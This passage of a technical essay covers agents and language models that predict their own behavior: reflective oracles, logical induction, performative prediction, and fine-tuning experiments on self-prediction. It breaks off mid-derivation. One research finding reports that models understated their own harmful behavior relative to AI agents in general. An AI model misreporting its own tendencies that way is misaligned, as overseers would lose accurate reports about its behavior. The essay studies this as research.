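This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, but Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for finite collections of queries that turns the problem into a game. The method works when the programs consult the oracle only about queries in the collection, and at most B times each. With n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players, so the game for the inverting program has three. The first player chooses the oracle's answer. It earns p for answering no, and the probability that M outputs 1 for answering yes. The second player supplies the answer that M receives. The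 third plays a version of matching pennies against the second, which forces the second to copy the first player's probabilities. The first player randomizes only if its two payoffs are equal, which means 1 − x = p, so finding a Nash equilibrium of the game also finds the oracle's answer.

### Agents that consult the same oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities of their outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent has a helper program, E, which simulates the world under each action and then outputs 1 with probability

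(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if action 1 is better and below 1/2 if action 0 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, scaled to utilities of 1 and 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare them one pair at a time.

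The simulated world can contain other agents that consult the same oracle. Each makes a single query and stops, so the simulation finishes even if the agents' helper programs refer to one another. An agent's model of the world can also include the agent itself, because the agent is an ordinary program.

In matching pennies, let s be the probability that the player who wants to match shows heads, and t the probability that the other player does. With utilities of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and heads as action 1, the matcher's helper outputs 1 with probability t and the other player's helper does so with probability 1 − s. If t were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would lead the matcher to show heads every time. The other player's helper would then never output 1, so t would be 0. If t were below 1/2, it would have to be 1 by the same reasoning. So t must be 1/2, and s must be 1/2 by a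 similar argument. The players' choices are unpredictable because the oracle answers randomly, not because either agent tosses a coin.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules for their helper programs. In equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the other players' strategies. The oracle's rules impose the same condition, because they fix its answer when one action is better and allow any answer when the actions are equally good. The oracle can also answer at random, which gives an indifferent agent, such as the driver at the identical exits, the particular probability it needs.

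### Many oracles, none of them computable

The rules don't determine a unique oracle. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Its probability of outputting 1 equals the probability of a yes, which can consistently be 0, 1/2 or 1. Games can have several equilibria for similar reasons. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it, so the theory doesn't determine which fixed point the agents reach.

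No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could estimate, to within 0.1, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any query. We could then write a program D that estimates this probability for the query "Does D output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" and outputs 0 if the estimate is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If D outputs 0, the oracle must answer no with certainty, so the estimate is at most 0.1 and D outputs 1, a contradiction. If D outputs 1, the oracle must answer yes with certainty, so the estimate is at least 0.9 and D outputs 0, again a contradiction. The inverting program avoids this problem because it receives only one random answer, whereas D uses an estimate of the probability that the answer is yes.

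However, some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of approximations that converges to the right probability for each query. In general, we can't tell how close each approximation is. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved this in 2016 for programs with two outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to any finite number of outputs. Their construction uses a sequence of finite tables. Table k covers the first k queries and gives probabilities in multiples of 2^(−k), with programs run for at most k steps.

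Other reflective oracles are not even limit-computable. A fuller definition requires the oracle to also answer queries about programs that may run forever, as if the probability that a program never stops were divided between its possible outputs. For a program that never stops, the oracle can divide this probability in any way, so its answers can encode any probability distribution, including ones that no program can approximate.

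Wyeth and colleagues apply these oracles to a problem Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. Players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other if each gives some initial probability to the strategies the others actually use. The hard part is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players with beliefs about that class. Strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class, which includes every computable strategy. When the players repeat a known game forever, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

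The inverting program helps explain why earlier impossibility results don't apply. John Nachbar's results assume that every randomized strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, which at every step takes only actions that the randomized strategy gives more than some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues point to a strategy in their class that, at step t, consults the oracle about the t-th program and does the opposite, so it has no deterministic counterpart in the class.

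The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different problem, which is that rational players randomize only if two actions are worth exactly the same to them. This would almost never happen if their rewards included small random amounts. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-valued amounts fall outside their class, and that the oracle can make the two values equal by adjusting the players' beliefs through its answers about programs that never stop. This reply works within the theory, but the result then depends on exact ties that real agents have no obvious way to produce.

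Wyeth and colleagues themselves find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. They think the assumption makes more sense for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Fallenstein's agents compare actions by simulating what would follow from each. Self-AIXI, an idealized agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, does less planning. At each step, it uses a model of itself to predict its later actions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward given that prediction. The argument that it learns to act well requires its real policy to be among those its self-model includes, but Catt and colleagues gave no class of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle are such a class.

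Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues develop this approach for groups of agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Each agent predicts a single stream of its own observations and actions. Each of its hypotheses therefore describes a whole universe that includes the agent. To predict accurately, the agent must consider universes in which agents like it are making predictions.

Meulemans and colleagues build such agents with reflective oracles and with a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor predicts by taking a weighted average over programs that can consult an oracle. The oracle answers only questions about those predictions, such as whether the predicted probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, is above p. The oracle's answers affect what the programs do, which determines the predictions and therefore which answers are correct.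 Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every suitable weighting of the programs, some oracle gives answers consistent with the predictions that result from them, but they leave open whether there is only one.

Unlike a reflective oracle, the new oracle doesn't have to assign outputs to programs that never finish. But it requires all agents to start from the same weighting, and each program can consult it only a limited number of times per output bit. The agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

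These agents can predict their own actions accurately and still act badly. An agent may believe that departing from its usual behavior would be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs from that behavior, so it predicts its own actions correctly and never tests the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy look best. The driver who expects always to leave at the first exit is in a similar position.

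### Forecasts of a sequence that reacts to them

Reflective oracles also help with a problem in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of predicting a sequence of bits. The method averages over all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The resulting predictor isn't computable, so these hypotheses don't include any in which something computes its forecasts and reacts to them. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane used this to construct a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits depend on the predictor's forecasts. The ordinary predictor never becomes reliably confident about the even bits.

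With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses it averages over. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that the predictor's probability for the correct even bit then approaches 1, however the odd bits are generated. She also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. The predictor can never fall behind any hypothesis in its class by more than a fixed amount. If 1s kept appearing too often after forecasts near 0.3, a hypothesis that copied the predictor but raised those forecasts slightly would outperform it by an ever larger margin. That hypothesis is also in the class, so the 1s cannot keep appearing too often.

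We can apply this to a sequence that follows the threshold agent's rule, where the next bit is 1 exactly when the predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2. A forecast of 0.4 or less is always followed by a 1, so a calibrated predictor can make only finitely many such forecasts. Likewise, it can make only finitely many forecasts of 0.6 or more. The forecasts therefore approach 1/2, as the threshold agent's averaged reports did, and each forecast is as wrong as those reports were.

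### Logical induction

Logical induction reaches a similar result without an oracle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The central requirement is that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits at these prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines an efficient strategy as one whose trades for day *n* can be computed in time polynomial in *n*, but adds that this choice isn't crucial.

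The sentences can be about the prices themselves. For example, in a series of sentences, the one for day n might state that its own price on day n is below 0.8. If the price were 0.7, the sentence would be true, and a trader could buy a share for 70 cents and collect a dollar. If the price were 0.9, the sentence would be false, and a trader could sell a share for 90 cents and never have to pay out. Gaps like these can't persist, so the price converges to 0.8. Because the rules require the size of a trade to vary continuously with the price, traders can't profit from the tiny differences that remain. Continuity also lets Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem to show that suitable prices exist each day.

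Every sentence in the series is still either true or false, so a price of 0.8 is off by 0.2 or 0.8. The share of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80 percent again and again, as it would if each were true with probability 0.8. The inverting program with threshold p outputs 1 with probability p because the oracle's answers are random. In logical induction, by contrast, the prices are deterministic, and the sentences merely look random to traders who can't tell which side of 0.8 the price is on.

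Garrabrant and colleagues' procedure is computable, but they describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so a price may be far from the threshold on any given day. A reflective oracle, by contrast, gets the inverting program right on the first query.

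### Which assumptions language models fail to meet

A reflective oracle follows its rules for every program, given the program's complete code. A language model doesn't normally have a description of its parameters in its context, and it may not know its sampling settings. It must also predict itself by ordinary computation, which can't follow the oracle's rules for every program. These limits alone don't prevent a model from predicting itself accurately in particular cases, but the existence theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

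Nothing adjusts a model's random answers to make them consistent, either. Suppose a model answers whether its probability of choosing A is above 0.3, then chooses B after a yes and A after a no. To be consistent, it must answer yes in 70 percent of runs. If it answers yes in half of them, its probability of choosing A is 0.5, so the correct answer is always yes and half its answers are wrong. A random-number tool could supply the randomness, but the model would still have to work out that it needs a 70 percent chance of yes.

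The oracle also answers each query independently, while a model that answers the same question twice in one conversation has its first answer in context the second time. A model can also react directly to the number it reports, so the function from the reported probability to the actual one may be discontinuous and have no fixed point. The oracle avoids this only by giving programs yes-or-no answers and randomizing when the probability equals the threshold.

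The results about groups of agents assume a shared oracle. Copies of one model with the same settings come closest to having one, since they would give the same distribution of answers to the same question, but those answers could all be wrong in the same way. Models from different developers don't share a source of answers.

Finally, the convergence results assume exact Bayesian updating over one unbroken history. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers train language models on many separate pieces of data by gradient descent, which adjusts the model gradually. They consider it an open problem to make such training reliably approximate exact Bayesian updating. They also point out that a trained network always returns a prediction, because it never simulates an endless chain of agents predicting one another. But that prediction need not be a fixed point.

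## Training a model on behavior that the training changes

Training a model to predict its own choices can change those choices, even if each prediction is made in a separate context where it can't influence the choice it concerns. Suppose developers record how often a language model chooses A, then fine-tune it to report that frequency. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a limited set of examples, changes some of the same parameters that produce the model's choices. The model may then choose A more or less often than before, so the frequency it has learned to report may be wrong.

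Performative prediction is the general theory of such problems. Perdomo and three colleagues introduced it in 2020 for models whose predictions change the data developers later collect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes their example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank may charge higher interest to people with a poor rating, which makes them more likely to default, and applicants may rearrange their finances to get a better rating. In both cases the old data no longer describe the bank's customers. A new model fitted to new data will change their behavior again.

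### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map D takes θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that the model brings about when people use it. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. If people use a model θ′ and the developers test another model θ on the resulting data, the average loss is

Risk(θ, D(θ′)) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ′).

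A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on D(θ*), the data that θ* produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each model is evaluated on the data it produces. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous model produced, so a stable model is a fixed point of retraining.

In the simplest case of self-prediction, the model is a single number p, the reported probability of A. Let z be 1 if the choice is A and 0 if it is B, and let the loss be (z − p)². If A comes up with frequency f(p), the report with the lowest average loss on those choices is f(p). Retraining therefore replaces p with f(p), as repeated prediction did, and a report is stable when f(p) = p.

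Stable and optimal reports can differ. With f(p) = p, every report is stable, but only 0 and 1 are optimal, because they make the choice certain. The threshold agent, which picks A exactly when it reports less than 1/2, has no stable report. Its optimal report is 1/2, which gives the lowest possible loss, 1/4, even though the agent then always picks B.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that stability is easier to check than optimality. Developers can test whether a model is stable using only the data it brings about, but to show that it is optimal they need to know how every other model would do on the data that model would bring about. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal. They give conditions on the loss and the distribution map under which Risk(θ, D(θ)) is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that developers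 can search for its lowest point directly. A convex loss alone doesn't guarantee that the risk is convex. For self-prediction, stability is the more useful standard, because an optimal report can be as inaccurate as the threshold agent's.

### When retraining converges

The main convergence theorem uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity, L, is how far the data can move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance δ apart, their distributions are at most Lδ apart. This is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
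- The smoothness, β, is how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss. If a data point moves by δ, the slope with respect to the model's parameters changes by at most βδ.
- The strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A large γ makes a steep-sided bowl, whose lowest point is hard to shift.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ρ = Lβ/γ is below one. Suppose the developers change the model in use by a distance δ. The data then move by at most Lδ, which changes the slope of the average loss at the old best model by at most βLδ. The slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so the new best model is at most βLδ/γ, or ρδ, away from the old one. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most ρ, and when ρ is below one, Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point.

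For the squared loss (z − p)², the slope is 2(p − z), so β and γ are both 2 and cancel. The distance between two distributions of choices is the difference between their probabilities of A, so L is the Lipschitz constant of f. In the worked example, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, ρ is 0.5.

Convergence is slow when ρ is close to one. At ρ = 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model, but at ρ = 0.99, halving it can take 69 rounds. At ρ = 1, retraining may never settle, as with f(p) = 1 − p. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* also cites examples in which retraining fails because the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth.

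Developers can force ρ below one by adding a penalty that makes the loss curve more sharply. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) caution in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this may eliminate the desirable stable models. Suppose we add p² to the loss in the worked example. The best report for choices with frequency f(p) is then f(p)/2, and ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Retraining now settles on a report of about 0.133, which is stable under the new loss but only half of A's actual frequency, 26.7 percent.

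### Why mixtures of models help

If behavior jumps at some value of the report, there may be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids this problem by letting developers keep several models and draw one at random each time. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on the data that the mixture brings about.

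The method uses an algorithm with low regret. In each of T rounds, the algorithm picks a model, and the developers observe one piece of data that this model brings about. The regret is the algorithm's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and it is low if it grows more slowly than T. The developers then pick one of the T models at random, each with equal probability. By the theorem, this mixture is stable in expectation to within Regret/T.

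The proof compares the mixture with any fixed replacement. On the data the developers saw, the replacement's average advantage is at most Regret/T, by the definition of regret. Other data from the same models might have favored the replacement more or less, but each observation is drawn from the distribution of the model then in use, so these differences average to zero. The proof requires a bounded loss but no assumption about D, because the algorithm's guarantee holds even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data. For squared loss, the remaining error shrinks roughly as (log T)/T.

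Retraining on all the data so far has low regret under squared loss. It makes each report the average of the agent's past choices, so the threshold agent's reports approach 1/2, as they did under averaging earlier. Retraining on only the latest choice would make the reports alternate between 1 and 0.

If the agent always reported 1/2, it would always pick B, and a developer who saw this would retrain it to report 0. The mixture contains reports of exactly 1/2 and reports slightly below it, so its data contain about as many As as Bs. The developer judges a replacement on this pooled data, where no single report does better than 1/2, so the developer has no reason to retrain and the mixture is stable. Each report is still wrong by about 0.5, and someone who knew which model the developer had drawn could predict every choice correctly.

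### The cost of finding a stable model

A stable model exists whenever the map is continuous and the loss is strongly convex, but it may be very hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when ρ is even slightly above one, the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. This holds even with squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the parameters. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but there is probably no efficient general method for finding it.

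Part of the argument uses the averaging rule that stopped the cycles earlier. Let T be any continuous map whose fixed point is hard to find, and let

g(x) = (1 − w)x + wT(x).

Averaging again leaves the fixed points unchanged. If w is small, the Lipschitz constant of g is at most slightly above one, so g corresponds to a retraining problem with ρ only slightly above one. An efficient method for solving all such problems would therefore also find fixed points of T. But the gap between g(x) and x is only w times the gap between T(x) and x, so the solution for g has to be correspondingly more precise. The threshold therefore depends on the precision the developer wants. For a precision of ε, the problem becomes hard when ρ exceeds one by an amount proportional to ε, and Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient method that works when the excess is at most proportional to ε⁴.

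The difficulty comes from having many parameters. With two options and one reported probability, repeatedly halving the search interval finds a fixed point quickly for any value of ρ.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, count how many models developers must deploy to reach a stable mixture. This number matters because a company may collect plenty of data every day but have only a few dozen chances a year to replace its model. In self-prediction training, each deployment corresponds to a round of fine-tuning followed by a new measurement of the model's behavior.

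Their algorithm repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models, as bisection does to an interval. For a convex loss and d parameters, it reaches a precision of ε in about d log(1/ε) deployments, whatever the distribution map. Reaching a precision of 0.0001 therefore takes about twice as many deployments as reaching 0.01. If the number of deployments grew in proportion to 1/ε, it would take a hundred times as many. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, at high precision, no method can do much better in the worst case.

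When ρ is at most one, developers can replace the mixture with a single stable model by averaging the parameters of all the models in it. This works even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining may cycle. The mixture must satisfy a slightly stronger form of stability, which Farina and Perdomo's algorithm provides.

None of these theorems applies directly to the parameters of a language model. The loss isn't convex in those parameters, and a bound proportional to d is useless in practice when d is in the billions. The theory is more helpful if we treat the reported probability as the model, as in the worked example. The important quantity is then how much the label used in training affects the choice.

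### Labels from the old model

We can now read f(p) as the probability that a model chooses A in a new conversation after developers have trained it to report p. Suppose again that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and that the original model chooses A with probability 0.6. If training makes the model report its label exactly, and every round starts from the original model, the results are:

| Round | Label and learned report | Probability of A after training | Error |
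|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.4125 | 0.0125 |

After the first round, the report matches its label exactly, so a developer who tests it against the old recordings will find no error. The developer will see the error only by measuring the trained model's choices again. Further rounds move the report toward the fixed point, 0.4.

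Developers can't tell from the change in the first round whether more rounds will help. Suppose the first round lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.5. If fine-tuning produces 0.5 whatever the label is, f is flat and the second round gives an exact answer. If instead f(p) = 1.1 − p for labels near these values, the second round raises the probability back to 0.6 and the labels alternate forever. To distinguish these cases, developers have to train copies of the original model on different labels and compare how they behave.

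The model that each round starts from also matters. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that the world's response to a model doesn't depend on earlier models. Fine-tuning satisfies this assumption if the developers start every round from the original model. If they continue from the latest version, the effects of earlier rounds may accumulate, and f may change from one round to the next.

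When a model predicts a choice in the same context where it makes that choice, the report can also change the choice. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model that reports a probability p of choosing A then chooses A with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. Labels from conversations without a report would teach the model to say 0.6, after which it would choose A half the time. To teach it the right answer, developers would have to record the choices that follow a report, use their frequency as the next label, and repeat. This process would lead to 0.4, where the report matches the frequency, even if training had no effect on behavior.

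### Training models to predict a single reply

*Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues, was an early attempt to train models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to predict their own behavior. The researchers recorded a model's reply to a prompt, then trained the model to answer questions about that reply, such as what its second character would be or whether it would favor the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They used 30,000 training examples from six datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy on six other datasets, kept for testing, rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

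Binder and colleagues noticed that the training slightly changed how the model replied to ordinary prompts. They therefore scored the trained model, which they called M1, on how well it predicted its own replies after the training. They also trained a second model to predict M1, using M1's replies as labels. The second model thus learned from the same behavior it was tested on, while M1 had learned from the behavior of the original model. This should have given the second model a slight advantage.

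M1 still predicted its own behavior more accurately. Llama predicted its own replies with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, reached 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted it with 36.6 percent. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

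One test measured how well a model predicts its own random choices. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. If asked what the second character of its answer would be, it should say "a" 70 percent of the time. The researchers sampled each kind of answer 20 times per prompt and compared the frequencies. For Llama, the average gap fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own replies. Another model trained to predict Llama had a gap of 21.3 points.

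This is impressive because the training labels were generated at temperature zero and contained no information about how often the model gave other answers. But the model gave only a single character each time, never a probability, and the match appeared only in the frequencies over many runs. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its reply and then works out the second character. A model could match its own frequencies this way without being able to report any of them as a number.

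### Training models to predict rates

Blandfort and Pawar trained models to report numbers. They used questions about 151 kinds of behavior, where Yes affirms the behavior in some questions and No affirms it in others. A model's acquiescence gap is how much more often it affirms a behavior when that means saying Yes than when it means saying No. For example, if it affirms a behavior 80 percent of the time when Yes affirms it and 50 percent when No does, the gap is 0.3. Blandfort and Pawar chose this measure because the gaps of different models are barely correlated, so general knowledge of AI models helps little in predicting them.

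They showed each model a group of similar questions and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with Yes. The label was the rate of Yes answers they had measured before training. They then tested the trained models on 40 kinds of behavior left out of training and measured each model's behavior again.

| Model | Change in the gap | Correlation with own behavior before training | Correlation with original target after training | Correlation with own behavior after training |
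|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behavior, including their behavior after training. But the training also changed that behavior, most of all in Llama. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem and conclude that a model trained for a single round partly describes itself as it was before training.

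Qwen2.5's results fit this conclusion best, because its predictions were closer to the old target than to its new behavior. Llama's results are evidence against it, even though Llama's behavior changed most. Blandfort and Pawar also say that a model comes closer to a fixed point when its behavior changes less, but DeepSeek's behavior changed least and its self-predictions were the least accurate. With only four models, any such pattern is uncertain.

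Correlation is also a poor test of whether a prediction is a fixed point. If training lowered every gap by 0.2, the old labels would still have a correlation of 1 with the new behavior, but each would be wrong by 0.2. To tell whether the models' reports had become consistent, we would need the average size of their errors against the new measurements, and more rounds of training to see whether the reports converged.

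Training also made Gemma's behavior more typical and therefore easier for anyone to predict, which can look like self-knowledge. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.408, but the correlation between its behavior and the average behavior of other models also rose, by 0.119. Blandfort and Pawar subtract the second increase from the first, which leaves a gain of 0.289. For Llama, the same subtraction reduces the gain from 0.218 to 0.092.

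The gains were also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar gave four models the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*, with 30,000 questions about single replies. Llama's accuracy on questions of this type rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2 to 70.2 percent. But when they asked Llama how often it would behave in various ways, the correlation with its actual behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Conversely, training on rates improved some reports about rates but didn't consistently help when the models could see the exact test questions.

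Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation as a hypothesis. When a model reads a prompt, its internal calculations already contain information about the reply it is likely to give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single calculation, so the model can only memorize it. If this is right, the probability of a one-token choice, which the model computes in a single step, should be easier to learn than the probability of a choice that follows a long passage of reasoning, which depends on many possible passages.

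### Reinforcement learning and fresh labels

Zeng and colleagues trained self-prediction with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn higher rewards. They first built a benchmark with nine kinds of questions about a model's own behavior, covering mathematics, programming, safety and fairness. For instance, a model might have to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, or how often its code would have a certain feature.

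On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 gave an estimate of 0.92 for a feature that appeared in one of five programs. The score is one minus the squared error, so this estimate scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.2)², or about 0.48. In its reasoning, the model had mentioned the approach that the other four programs took but treated it as rare.

If an edit changes a model's answer in only 5 percent of cases, the model can get a raw score of 95 percent by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple predictor that uses only the model's overall behavior. They call the difference skill, and it is zero when the model does no better than the simple predictor.

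The training questions came from about 100 other datasets. A model earned a reward for accuracy and a bonus for using the right format. Training on a mixture of question types raised the average skill of all three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Training on one type often helped with others too, though unevenly. When the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy the correct answers, performance on other types of question collapsed. Blandfort and Pawar also used supervised fine-tuning, which may partly explain why their gains were narrow.

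Zeng and colleagues computed most of their labels once, from the model before training. They expected these labels to stay accurate enough because training changed the model only slightly. To check, they ran a version that periodically recomputed the labels from the current model, and found no significant difference in performance. When the model had to write an edit that would change its own answer, they instead tested each proposed edit during training.

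The result suggests that old labels did little harm in this experiment, but it doesn't rule out a fixed-point problem elsewhere. Some of the labels would stay the same even if behavior changed. If a model's most common answer falls from 90 to 80 percent of its replies, a label that records the rate would be off by ten points, but a label that records whether an edit changes the most common answer may be unaffected. The benchmark also included questions about rates, but the comparison was of performance and didn't directly measure whether each report matched the behavior that followed.

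Reinforcement learning could avoid old labels if developers measured the current model's choices every time they computed a reward. This would take more computation, and whether it led to a consistent report would depend on how the developers rewarded reports that change the choice.

### Do models have privileged knowledge of themselves?

A model has privileged self-knowledge if it can predict its own behavior better than an equally capable outsider with the same information. Better predictions after training aren't enough to show this, since the model may have learned patterns from the training data that any model could learn.

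*Looking Inward* provides the best evidence for such knowledge, because the advantage held in both directions between GPT-4o and Llama. Blandfort and Pawar object that a second model trained on limited examples is a weak baseline. In their own experiments, the average behavior of other models had a correlation of 0.53 with a model's behavior, compared with 0.24 for the model's predictions of itself when given the exact questions. This comparison is demanding because the average uses measured behavior, while the model has to make a forecast. But it shows how much of a model's behavior an outsider can predict without consulting it.

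For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar gave the models and a separate predictor, Claude Sonnet 4, the same records of the models' measured behavior in related situations. The models' predictions of their own behavior had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions. Larger models were no better at reporting their own tendencies, though the data were too limited to rule out a small improvement. The models also understated their own harmful behavior, giving estimates that were 0.15 lower on average than when the same question was about AI agents in general.

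Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction either. After training on questions about how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Between Qwen and GPT-OSS, however, each had an advantage in predicting its own behavior. A model's general ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

These results are compatible if models have some privileged access to the reply they are about to give but little or none to their tendencies across many situations. This would also fit Introspect-Bench, where models had a small advantage on questions about single prompts. The conclusion is tentative because Zeng and colleagues also asked mostly about single prompts and got mixed results.

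A model doesn't need privileged knowledge to make a consistent self-prediction, because developers could find the fixed point by measuring the model from outside and then train it to report that number. Privileged knowledge would still help if the model's behavior later changed, since a report based on its current parameters could change too, while a memorized number would not.

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions about itself follow a change in its behavior. They took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behavior and trained it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. This training changed how it answered other prompts. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new replies 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent of the time. The predictions had partly followed the change in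 behavior, but most were still wrong.

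## Whether scoring for accuracy rewards a consistent prediction

Developers who want a model to predict its own choices might reward it with a score for accuracy. But when the prediction can influence the choice, the prediction with the highest expected score is usually wrong. The model can raise its score by stating the right probability or by stating one that makes its choice easier to predict, and the best-scoring prediction is a compromise between the two.

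### Why the usual scores reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p of A. Let y be 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two scores are in common use:

- The quadratic score, or Brier score, is −(y − p)².
- The logarithmic score is ln p if A happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

If A has probability q whatever the forecaster reports, the expected quadratic score is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

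The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), so the best report is p = q. With q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of −0.21, compared with −0.25 for a report of 0.9. The expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score is again highest at p = q.

A score is strictly proper if the honest report always has a higher expected score than any other. Some natural measures of accuracy are not strictly proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between the outcome y and the reported probability p, a forecaster who believed the true probability q was 0.7 would do best to report 1.

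The two scores differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. If the forecaster gives A a probability of zero and A happens, the quadratic score is −1 and the logarithmic score is minus infinity. Developers use the logarithmic score to train language models on text, so a model scores better the more probability it gave to the token that came next.

All of this assumes that q stays the same when the report changes. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* points out. In same-context self-prediction, the probability of A is f(p), so the assumption fails unless f is constant.

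### How influence changes the best report

When the report affects the choice, the expected quadratic score is

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The error, p − f(p), is zero at a fixed point. The variance, f(p)(1 − f(p)), measures how unpredictable the choice is, from zero when the choice is certain to 0.25 when both options are equally likely. Because the choice probability f(p) depends on the report p, the report affects both the error and the variance.

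Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2(p − 0.6), so that raising the report by ten percentage points raises the probability of A by two. The only fixed point is 0.6. The error contributes −1.28(p − 0.6) to the slope of the expected score, and the variance contributes 0.04 + 0.08(p − 0.6). Together they give

0.04 − 1.2(p − 0.6),

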